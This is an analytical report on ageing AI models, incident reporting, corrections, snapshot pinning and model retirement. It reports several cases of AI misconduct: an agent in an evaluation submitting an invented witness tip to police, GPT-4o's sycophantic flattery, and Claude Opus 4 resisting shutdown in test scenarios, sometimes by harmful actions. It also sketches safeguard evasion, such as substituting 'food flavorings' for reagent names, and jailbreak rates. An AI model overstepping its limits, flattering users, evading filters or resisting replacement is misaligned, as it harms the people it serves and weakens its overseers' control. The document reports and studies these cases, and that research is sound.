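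Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, was about nine months old, but its age explains very little. The tip didn't depend on outdated facts, and nobody had attacked the model. The same weights would presumably have produced much the same result on release day, given the same page and instructions.

The model's access explains more, since it was on the live internet and could submit forms. Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not ordinary forms. Pan and colleagues argue that rules for an agent should be permissions it cannot override. Blocking form submissions would have stopped the tip however the model interpreted its instructions.

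Nobody told the police for 81 days, a failure of oversight that old weights and internet access don't explain. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these", which suggests that its earlier monitoring did not reliably catch them.

The model was also at fault, for reasons unrelated to ageing. A sensible person with the same incomplete instructions would not have invented a witness statement about a murder. The best explanation is that the model already had this flaw, its access let it act on the flaw, and poor oversight let the problem go unreported for so long.

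Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier might not have helped in the Philadelphia case, because visiting live websites was the task and there may have been nothing to flag. The police had the tip in their records but no easy way to tell that an AI system had written it. Standard identifiers for AI agents might have helped, but Rao and colleagues describe these as immature.

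Anthropic included the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude exploited a software flaw or worked around restrictions. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for this case, though a spam filter at the receiving end helped limit the impact.

### Monitoring and reporting duties

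In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps providers show they comply with the Act. Under Measure 3.5, providers that follow the code must keep gathering and analysing information about a model after release, using both internal and external methods. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the code does not specify how to analyse the data. Two companies could therefore follow it, hold similar data and still disagree about whether a risk was growing.

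A serious incident under the Act is one that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

For high-risk AI systems, the Act allows up to two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. The code uses the same periods for general-purpose models and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. All these periods start when the provider learns of the incident, so they give it no direct incentive to detect incidents sooner.

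California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also covers some events that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York will have a similar law from 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

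The Philadelphia tip would probably not have triggered either the European or the Californian duty, since it hurt nobody and did not involve deceiving Anthropic to escape its controls. Many kinds of ageing would also go unreported. If a model's medical advice slowly becomes outdated and mildly harms thousands of people, each case may be too minor to report. When companies file reports in the EU, the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, so other providers may learn nothing.

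Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. Critics usually object that authorities would have too much to read, especially if staff had to review each report by hand. A short form for near misses that did not automatically trigger an investigation would avoid much of that work, and would have suited the Philadelphia case.

### The cost in privacy

Better monitoring usually means reading or storing more of what people write. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and some use them in place of a therapist. A company that keeps these conversations could misuse them or have them stolen. Removing names protects users only partly. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data, and Rao and colleagues note that the times and details of an agent's actions can be enough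 to identify its user.

People who expect someone to read their conversations may also stop asking about embarrassing or dangerous subjects, even when they most need help. That would harm them and make the logs a worse guide to what users need.

The argument for keeping logs is that victims have interests too. A provider that keeps no logs can't find the other 299 people who were advised to take the withdrawn drug. Deleting conversations after 30 days protects users, but it destroys the evidence of any problem that takes 81 days to discover. Keeping flagged conversations longer than others is a reasonable compromise for known kinds of misuse, but it fails for problems that nobody has yet thought to flag, including many of the problems of an ageing model.

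The balance between monitoring and privacy should depend on what the system can do. A model that only chats about recipes doesn't justify much surveillance, while an agent that can move money or submit forms needs a detailed record of its actions, which is often less personal than a record of its conversations. The privacy objection mostly doesn't apply to a company's internal tests. The Philadelphia test used public web pages and tasks the model had made up, so Anthropic could have checked the transcript the same day without reading any customer's messages.

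## Correcting a model without retiring it

A provider can usually correct a confirmed fault in a hosted model while people keep using the model. Six common remedies compare roughly as follows, with speed measured from when the provider knows what is wrong.

| Remedy | Speed | What it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Days to weeks | New jailbreaks, newly banned material | They miss disguised requests and block harmless ones |
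| Changed instructions | Hours | Outdated facts, dated wording | The model may not follow them |
| Further training | Weeks to months | Dated norms, bad habits | It can damage other abilities |
| Return to an earlier snapshot | About a day | A fault that an update introduced | Older faults and older knowledge come back |
| Limits on users or features | Minutes to hours | Known abusers, risky new tools and uses | Banned users open new accounts, and honest ones lose features |
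| Temporary suspension | Hours | Any serious fault, while staff work on a repair | Everyone loses the service and the fault remains |

Filters are useful against new jailbreaks because a provider can retrain them without changing the model. They are weakest when the prompt and the answer each look harmless on their own. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who got a model to write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents. The resulting answer would look harmless to a filter that didn't also check the prompt.

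Instructions work best when they give the model information it lacks, such as the list of safer library versions in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Further training can correct habits that are hard to describe in a rule, but it is slow. For example, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

Providers often start with a fast remedy and follow it with a slower one. In 2025, OpenAI first sent ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which handled them better. That October it retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle them equally well and began sending some of them to that model instead.

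Engineers under time pressure tend to prefer quick measures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found in Microsoft's records that improvised fixes ended 22.4% of incidents, rollbacks 15.2%, and new code 7.6%. About 85% of these incidents were slow services or failed deployments, so the figures are weak evidence about how engineers handle unsafe answers. In 3.8% of incidents the content filter malfunctioned, letting harmful material through or blocking valid requests.

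### The 2023 framework

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) took the methods security teams use to respond to computer break-ins and adapted them to the most capable AI models. They were mainly worried about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, but most of their steps also suit lesser faults.

In the first stage, preparation, the developer works out which harms are plausible, decides what evidence will trigger a response, and writes down who may act on it. It also agrees on fallbacks with customers whose services people depend on. A fallback could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The developer's contracts should give it the right to restrict the model, so that it doesn't have to negotiate this in an emergency.

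In one example, the trigger is evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. During the monitoring stage, staff check that the alert is real and pass it to someone with the authority to respond. The execution stage starts with containment, which could mean disabling the user's account, or limiting the model to approved users and returning everyone else to its predecessor. Remediation then addresses the cause, perhaps through retraining. If the user has already circulated the design, staff can no longer contain that incident, but remediation can still prevent similar incidents.

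In the recovery stage, the developer tests the repair, ideally with outside help, before restoring full service. It also tells customers what happened and investigates why its earlier tests missed the danger.

O'Brien and colleagues consider who should be able to stop a model. They cite Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line halt it. In a hypothetical scenario, a model hijacks other users' requests at night, and the head of the security team shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep.

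"Deployment Corrections" (2023) sorts corrections into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use a model, restrictions on features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. It does not list changing a model's instructions, and it treats returning to an earlier model mainly as a fallback for customers. OpenAI used both methods in April 2025.

The main obstacle they foresaw was commercial, because a shutdown can break customers' products and drive those customers to a less careful competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, but hardly any products depended on either by then.

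Some of this is now ordinary practice. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that four vendors offered, in part, documented procedures to slow access, suspend a customer, retire a version and shut down a whole platform. Companies have also added automatic fallbacks for single requests. Anthropic says that when a filter blocks a question to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model often answers it instead. But nearly three years after the framework appeared, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still called for tested playbooks that staff could use to decide when to revoke access or go back to an earlier version.

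There is little evidence about which responses work. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies the responses in 6,893 records of AI incidents, with categories that include restrictions on a system, legal action and denial. Each record is based on a media article, so the data can't show whether an organisation did what it announced or whether the response helped.

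### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

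The suspension itself was quick. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute that evening. The script got a normal reply at 6:57 pm Pacific time and an error message at 6:59.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The company restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

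According to Anthropic, every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. If the finding is right, the suspension did very little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model, and customers lost nearly three weeks of service.

Anthropic has since proposed that the industry rate jailbreaks on four criteria:

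- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first of these. A shared scale could therefore help a government decide whether to demand a new filter or a suspension, as long as someone other than the developer can check the score.

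### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the GPT-4o case, the provider caused the fault by changing the weights. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened.

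The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. Raising their share to 40% puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.64, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

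The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as the training had, so it could miss the same problems. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favorable test and trial results, and it decided to launch the update.

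By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began returning all users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The rollback worked because the fault was only a few days old and the earlier snapshot didn't have it. Rolling back would not fix a jailbreak that works on every snapshot.

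Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said it would block a launch over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned an early trial for volunteers. In its first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, but it has done so unevenly. Its notes on a June 2025 voice update describe occasional drops in audio quality and unintended sounds, but its note on a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant is a single sentence about tone.

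Only weeks later, in June 2025, OpenAI had to reverse another update, a new snapshot of o4-mini. The tests before launch had again missed something, but this time automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags, so OpenAI withdrew the snapshot when it was less than a week old.

### What defences cost

*You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested seven defences on seven models that are now old. It measured lost accuracy with 570 exam questions, and wrongful refusals with 500 questions that sound dangerous but mostly aren't, such as how to kill a mosquito. These are some of the results before and after adding a defence.

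| Model | Defence | Correct answers | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Simple safety text added to the prompt | 65% → 66% | 8% → 38% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Specially tuned safety text | 77% → 80% | 9% → 6% |
| Llama 2 | Examples of refusals added to the prompt | 31% → 3% | 46% → 91% |
| Llama 3 | Further safety training | 66% → 62% | 19% → 95% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | Training to unlearn harmful knowledge | 18% → 50% | 7% → 42% |

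The same kind of defence could help one model and badly damage another. Llama 2 did so badly partly because it refused the examples meant to teach it when to refuse. Llama 3 refused more often after the training but didn't resist attacks any better. Attacks on it had already succeeded less than 5% of the time, and they succeeded slightly more often afterwards. Mistral's accuracy rose because the training happened to make it better at answering in the requested format.

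These refusal rates are far higher than ordinary users would have seen, because Mai and colleagues chose questions likely to cause refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) instead measured the effect of Anthropic's filters on 5,000 real conversations. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the amount of computing needed by 23.7%. They also cut the success rate of jailbreaks in Anthropic's tests from 86% to 4.4%.

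*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces both refusals of harmless requests and computing costs. It checks the model's internal activity during every exchange, which takes very little computation, and uses a stronger classifier only on suspicious exchanges. Anthropic reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and adds about 1% to computing costs. Testers found one high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts.

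Suppose that 10 in every million requests are jailbreaks that would work without filters. The first filters would stop about 9.5 of them and wrongly block 3,800 harmless requests, or 400 for each jailbreak stopped. The newer filters would wrongly block 500, or about 50 for each jailbreak stopped.

An average can also hide serious effects on a small group of users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Most users would seldom notice this, but it made the model nearly useless to biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it, which cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The model still could not be used for professional work in virology,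 toxicology and drug development.

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that limited its help with developing advanced language models. The safeguard was hidden, so users couldn't take it into account. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible.

### Pinned snapshots and moving aliases

Companies that build on a model often want it to stay the same. They can *pin* a snapshot, which means specifying one fixed version in their software instead of an alias. A hospital that has spent a month testing its software on one snapshot wouldn't want to be switched to another overnight.

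A customer may not be able to tell from a model's name alone whether its weights can change. Anthropic gives an updated model a new identifier, but OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant under the same name in May 2026, both in ChatGPT and in its API, through which other companies' software uses the model.

When a provider repairs a fault in a model's weights, the repair comes in a new snapshot, so customers pinned to the old one keep using the faulty version. Suppose the fault causes 10 harms a day and 30% of requests come from pinned customers. Their requests still cause 3 harms a day after the repair. If they take 60 days to switch, the fault causes 180 harms that moving everyone at once would have prevented.

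Customers have good reasons to be slow to switch to a new snapshot. Retraining can change a model's answers on any subject, as the results for Llama 3 and Mistral show, whereas a security patch for ordinary software may change only a few lines. Moving everyone to each new snapshot at once would also have given pinned customers the flattering version of GPT-4o. It is usually better to let customers pin a snapshot, tell them plainly when a new one repairs a safety fault, and put a filter on the old one until they have moved.

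A filter on the provider's computers can protect customers who have pinned a model version, without any action on their part. But because the provider controls the systems that run the model, pinning doesn't prevent every unexpected change. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's reasoning time in one ChatGPT setting and didn't restore it until 4 February.

### When updates end

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a "legacy" model as one that "will no longer receive updates" and that the company might later retire. Anthropic's snapshots have fixed weights, so the important updates are those to the filters and other safeguards around a model, and the definition leaves unclear whether a legacy model would still get them. Anthropic's current list doesn't mark any model as legacy, so there is no practice to go by yet.

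Most safeguards outside a model's weights could continue even if the weights don't change. A provider can still ban accounts, limit requests, switch off a tool or pass risky questions to a newer model. It can also connect an old model to current information through search. Anthropic ran newer filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 after releasing it, so a model can get better protection without new weights.

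It is less certain that a provider will do this work for an old model. A filter that reads only text can serve many models at once, so keeping it up to date for an old one takes little extra work. A check on internal activity probably has to be fitted to each model separately, which gives the provider a reason to leave old models out. Old attacks still worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which suggests that providers may not keep the defenses of older models up to date.

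Some faults are also hard to correct without changing the model itself. A filter for flattery would have to check almost every friendly answer, and a model that relies on old medical rules may misapply the new ones even when a search finds them. If OpenAI had discovered GPT-4o's flattery after it had stopped training the model and no longer had the earlier snapshot, it could have changed the model's instructions, restricted its use, or withdrawn it.

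## Retiring a model

A provider can also stop offering a hosted model altogether. Companies do this routinely, often one to three years after release, and rarely as an emergency measure. Their notices usually name a replacement but don't mention any fault in the retired model.

### Lifecycle states and notice periods

OpenAI puts each model in its API in one of three states. An active model has no announced shutdown date. A deprecated model has a shutdown date but works until then. After shutdown, the standard API no longer accepts requests for the model. Anthropic uses four states: active, legacy, deprecated and retired. A deprecated Anthropic model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. Requests to a retired model return an error.

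OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are using a model they plan to retire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and at least three for image models and specialised variants, such as versions for coding. Preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI may also give less notice if "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for any publicly released model. It also commits to keeping each active model available until at least a set date, which for recent models is a year after release.

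| Model | Snapshot date | Notice | Shutdown | Days' notice | Age at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o (two snapshots) | 6 August and 20 November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | 29 and 26 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 | 14 months |

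Anthropic used to give more than its minimum notice in some cases, including 189 days for Claude Opus 3. It has given 60 to 62 days' notice for every retirement date announced since December 2025.

OpenAI's rule called for six months' notice before GPT-4o was retired, but the company gave three. It gave the same notice for GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a guide for people who run websites, pointed out the shortfall within a week and found no reason in OpenAI's entry. OpenAI's page still gives no reason, and the entry doesn't invoke the exception for safety or compliance. The reason matters to customers because they should stop using the model at once if the problem is safety, but can otherwise take the full three months. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) confirmed that the January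 date still stood in late November.

A recommended replacement may itself be retired soon after the models it replaces. In June 2026, OpenAI advised customers to switch to gpt-image-2. It has since announced that gpt-image-2 will shut down on 10 February 2027, ten weeks after the models it was meant to replace.

### Different dates on other clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to models that other companies developed. If the cloud company operates the service, it makes its own promises to customers, so its retirement dates can differ from the developer's. Anthropic's dates apply wherever Anthropic runs the service, even on another company's cloud, but not on Amazon Bedrock or the version of Claude that Google manages.

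AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers models that Amazon's cloud business launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026. AWS promises to keep each model for at least 12 months and to give at least six months' notice before retiring it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 will therefore run on Bedrock until 8 April 2027, more than four months past Anthropic's own retirement date. Claude Sonnet 4 also stayed on Bedrock for about four months after Anthropic retired it. AWS still discourages the use of outgoing models. It closes them to new customers, may cut off existing customers after 15 days without use, and warns of higher prices in the final months.

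A cloud provider may retire a model earlier or later than its developer does. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4o on 1 October, well before OpenAI's own date, and GPT-5 on 6 February 2027, eight weeks after OpenAI's. ChatGPT has a separate timetable. The day after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, Patel (2026) asked on Microsoft's forum whether a working system was about to stop working, in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*.

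These differences are mostly an inconvenience when a model is just old, but they matter more when it is dangerous, because one cloud could keep serving the same weights for months after the developer had withdrawn them from its own. For newer models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets the notice at either six months or 45 days, except for GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's terms, including their exception for safety. Following the developer's terms seems better, because one decision can then end access in both places.

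### Retiring a model because of a danger

NIST's guidance bases the decision to stop using a model on risk rather than a fixed schedule. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's voluntary framework to models of this kind. It quotes the framework's advice that when a system presents unacceptable risks, for example because severe harm is already happening, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risks well enough. Under the framework, organisations should also decide in advance who is responsible for replacing or deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and have the means to do it.

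Ordinary notice periods would be far too long for such a case. If a new attack caused 20 harms a day, as in the earlier example, about 3,660 would occur during OpenAI's six months of notice. OpenAI's safety exception allows for shorter notice. Anthropic's page has no such exception to its 60 days, but the company suspended Claude Fable 5 within hours when the US government restricted it.

NIST uses the word "until," so its advice is closer to suspension than to retirement. Suspending first is probably right, because the provider can stop the harm and decide later whether the model is worth repairing. The phrase "in a safe manner" also matters, because switching off a model that a hospital depends on could hurt patients. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to agree on fallbacks with customers, which would make a sudden stop less dangerous.

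The "intended use" test works poorly for some kinds of ageing, because a model can do exactly what its developer intended and still break a new law. The provider then has to rely on the broader advice about unacceptable risk, which requires someone to judge what is unacceptable.

### The reasons companies give

OpenAI and Anthropic both begin their retirement pages by saying, in almost the same words, that they retire older models as they launch "safer and more capable" ones. The more specific reasons they give are mostly about running a service.

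Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) adds that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. A provider has to keep each model loaded on some machines even when few people use it. If ten old models each needed at least 20 machines, they would occupy at least 200.

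In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT, citing their limited use and its wish to serve its newest models better. OpenAI had told developers by email that it was retiring an earlier group of API models to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models, according to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its developer forum. OpenAI did not name a hazard in the models in either announcement.

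A company that retired models for safety would still retire them if computing were free. Anthropic, however, hopes to make its past models publicly available again at some point, which would make little sense if it thought them too dangerous to offer. Limited computing capacity therefore seems to be its deciding reason. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, which gives different reasons in different announcements.

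### Whether successors are safer

Even if safety isn't the main motive, retiring a model could make its users safer if the replacement is better. JailMeter suggested that newer models resist jailbreaks better, but it didn't tailor its attacks to each model.

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, made new attacks for each model. Gemma is a family of open-weight models from Google, so researchers can test old and new generations side by side. Mitra's program combined 400 harmful requests with tricks such as role play or encoded text. Over 200 rounds, it altered the attacks and kept the most successful one for each combination of trick, encoding and type of harm. An attack counted as successful if another model classified the reply as harmful and not a refusal. Mitra ran the process three times for each generation and averaged the results.

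| Generation | All attacks | Cybercrime | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 70.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 1.9% | 52.8% |

A user who moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 would have got a model that was easier to attack. Gemma 4 was harder to attack overall than either earlier model, but it was still much worse than Gemma 2 on misinformation.

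The evidence for the setback is suggestive. All three runs on Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But with only three runs per version, chance alone would completely separate the results of two versions 10% of the time (in 2 of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three). Mitra therefore doesn't call the difference statistically significant. The judge was also imperfect. A larger model checked 46 replies that the judge had labelled harmful and gave the same label to 34.

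Mitra then replayed the attacks made for one generation on the others, and fewer than 8% succeeded. A company that checks an upgrade by rerunning old attacks may therefore conclude that the new model is safer than it is. Attacks made for Gemma 2 succeeded 19% of the time on that model and less than 7% of the time on Gemma 3, but attacks made for Gemma 3 succeeded 34% of the time. Changing models makes an attacker's existing attacks less useful, but this may last only until the attacker builds new ones.

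In a broader comparison, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used their testing system, PandaGuard, to try 19 kinds of attack on 49 models. They also found that safety did not consistently improve with release date, and that newer models differed from one another more than older ones did. Some Qwen3 models did worse than the older Qwen2.5. Attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time against GPT-4o, which was among the most resistant models, but more than 20% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, which was released later. They used one small model to write the attacks for every target, so stronger attackers might have done better against all of them. The comparison also mixes companies that put very different amounts of work into safety, whereas a customer whose model is retiring usually moves to a newer model from the same company.

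Comparisons between models from the same company are more relevant to retirement, and their results favor newer models more. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models write more secure code. They gave 32 models from seven families 119 programming tasks, collected 100 answers to each, and tested whether every program worked and whether it withstood attack. In all seven families, the newest main model produced more code that passed both tests than the first main model did.

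Every model family still produced some code that worked but was insecure. Such code made up about 30% of GPT-4o's answers, 10% of GPT-5's and 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Replacing GPT-4o with either successor would have been a clear improvement, but moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would not have helped further. Some weaknesses also came back. GPT-4o's working programs never failed the test for reading beyond the end of a block of memory, while those from OpenAI's newest models sometimes did. Someone who programs mostly in C, where such errors are common, could be worse off in that respect after an upgrade.

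OpenAI suggests replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna, which Santos de Moura and colleagues didn't include in their study. Its smaller predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses they examined most closely. That result is a good reason to test GPT-6 Luna before switching, though it doesn't prove that GPT-6 Luna has a problem.

It is therefore reasonable to claim that successors are safer on average over the long term, but not to count on the next version being safer. Providers could make this easier to check by including both models' results on newly made attacks with each retirement notice. Retiring a model can also improve safety even if its successor isn't better at everything. OpenAI scheduled the last snapshots of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which were still vulnerable to old jailbreaks, for shutdown in autumn 2026. A forgotten chatbot that still relied on one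 would stop working, which may be safer than leaving it online unmaintained.

### The long withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o shows why providers find some models hard to withdraw. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and it became the default model for hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made it the default.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that many users were angry. They organised under the hashtag #Keep4o and praised the older model's tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency. Some relied on it for work, while others used it as a confidant or romantic partner. OpenAI restored the model for paying users and said it would give substantial notice before removing it again.

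By then OpenAI also faced lawsuits over the model. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company in California in August 2025. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits in November, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged suicide or delusions.

That same month, an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. Roon later apologised for the wording but still argued that training on people's ratings had made the model so good at pleasing them that they campaigned to save it, and that the campaign was itself evidence of the problem. The April 2025 update, which made the model flatter users, gives the argument some support.

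People can become dependent on a model in an unhealthy way, but they can also have ordinary reasons to defend it. Subscribers told OpenAI that they needed more time to move creative work to another model. On the developer forum, a user made a similar plea for GPT-5.1, saying that newer models had not fully preserved its behaviour. A petition cannot show whether unhealthy dependence or simple preference is more common.

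On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models offered more warmth and more control over style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The announcement did not mention the lawsuits or any safety concern about the model.

Out of 500 million users, 0.1% would still be half a million people. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so its share among people who could choose it was presumably higher. The 15 days' notice seems inconsistent with the promise of substantial notice, especially as later that year OpenAI gave users of the much less popular GPT-4.5 a month and users of o3 three months.

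The withdrawal continued in stages. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept access to GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI removed one chat version from the API in mid-February and the original May 2024 snapshot in October. It plans to shut down the two remaining main snapshots on 14 January 2027, about 17 months after it first tried to move everyone to GPT-5.

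### What retirement costs

Of the problems caused by retiring a model, broken software probably affects the most people. A chatbot that someone installed on a shop's website in 2024 may still request GPT-4o mini, and in January those requests will start to fail. The choice of model is often stored in a database, as Digital Matters warns, so the owner may not find it by searching the code. Switching models can also take more than changing a name. GPT-6 Luna costs less for each piece of text than the models it replaces, but by default it reasons before answering, which can slow replies, raise the total cost and break older plugins.

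Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's models also return an error if software changes "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are. A program that changed it on older models will fail on a newer one until someone edits the request.

Companies that have trained a model further on their own data lose more when it is retired. Their version shuts down with the underlying model, and OpenAI is ending the service they would have used to train a replacement. On the forum, one developer objected that people had spent disproportionate amounts of time adjusting such models. Microsoft was more generous and let customers' own versions of GPT-4o run until October 2027, a year longer than the standard model.

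Longer notice reduces most of these problems. With 60 days' notice, a hospital that needs a month to test a new model has enough time if it starts promptly, but one that needs three months has to begin before Anthropic announces the retirement. Anthropic also promises not to retire a model before a given date, which helps such customers plan if someone keeps track of the date.

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, old conversations continued with newer models instead of failing, so someone who returned to a months-long conversation got replies from a different model. For a person who was using GPT-4o as a companion, that may have been more upsetting than an error message. But the people who most need a gradual ending may also be those the model is harming. A long, announced wind-down with stronger safeguards would serve them better than 15 days' notice or indefinite access.

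Researchers also lose access to a model when it is retired. Anthropic acknowledges that there is still much to learn from past models, especially by comparing them with current ones. The loss is a particular problem for studies of ageing, which need yearly tests of the same snapshot. Claude Opus 4 was available for only 13 months, long enough for two such tests at most. Researchers can still use a retired model's stored answers for some comparisons, but not to find out how it would have responded to an attack invented later.

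### Reactions to replacement, and model welfare

Some of the drawbacks of retirement that Anthropic lists concern the models themselves. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred to resist by ethical means, but when the scenario left none, it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid the shutdown. Anthropic treats this behaviour as a safety risk of retirement, and says it can reduce the risk both by training models to respond better and by handling real retirements in ways that models are less likely to object to.

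The tests are weak evidence of what happens when a provider retires a chatbot, because testers wrote scenarios that removed the harmless options and an ordinary hosted model cannot control whether its provider keeps running it. The risk is greater for an agent with access to company email or to the computers that store its weights. Limiting such an agent's access before announcing a replacement would be a more dependable protection than relying on it not to resist.

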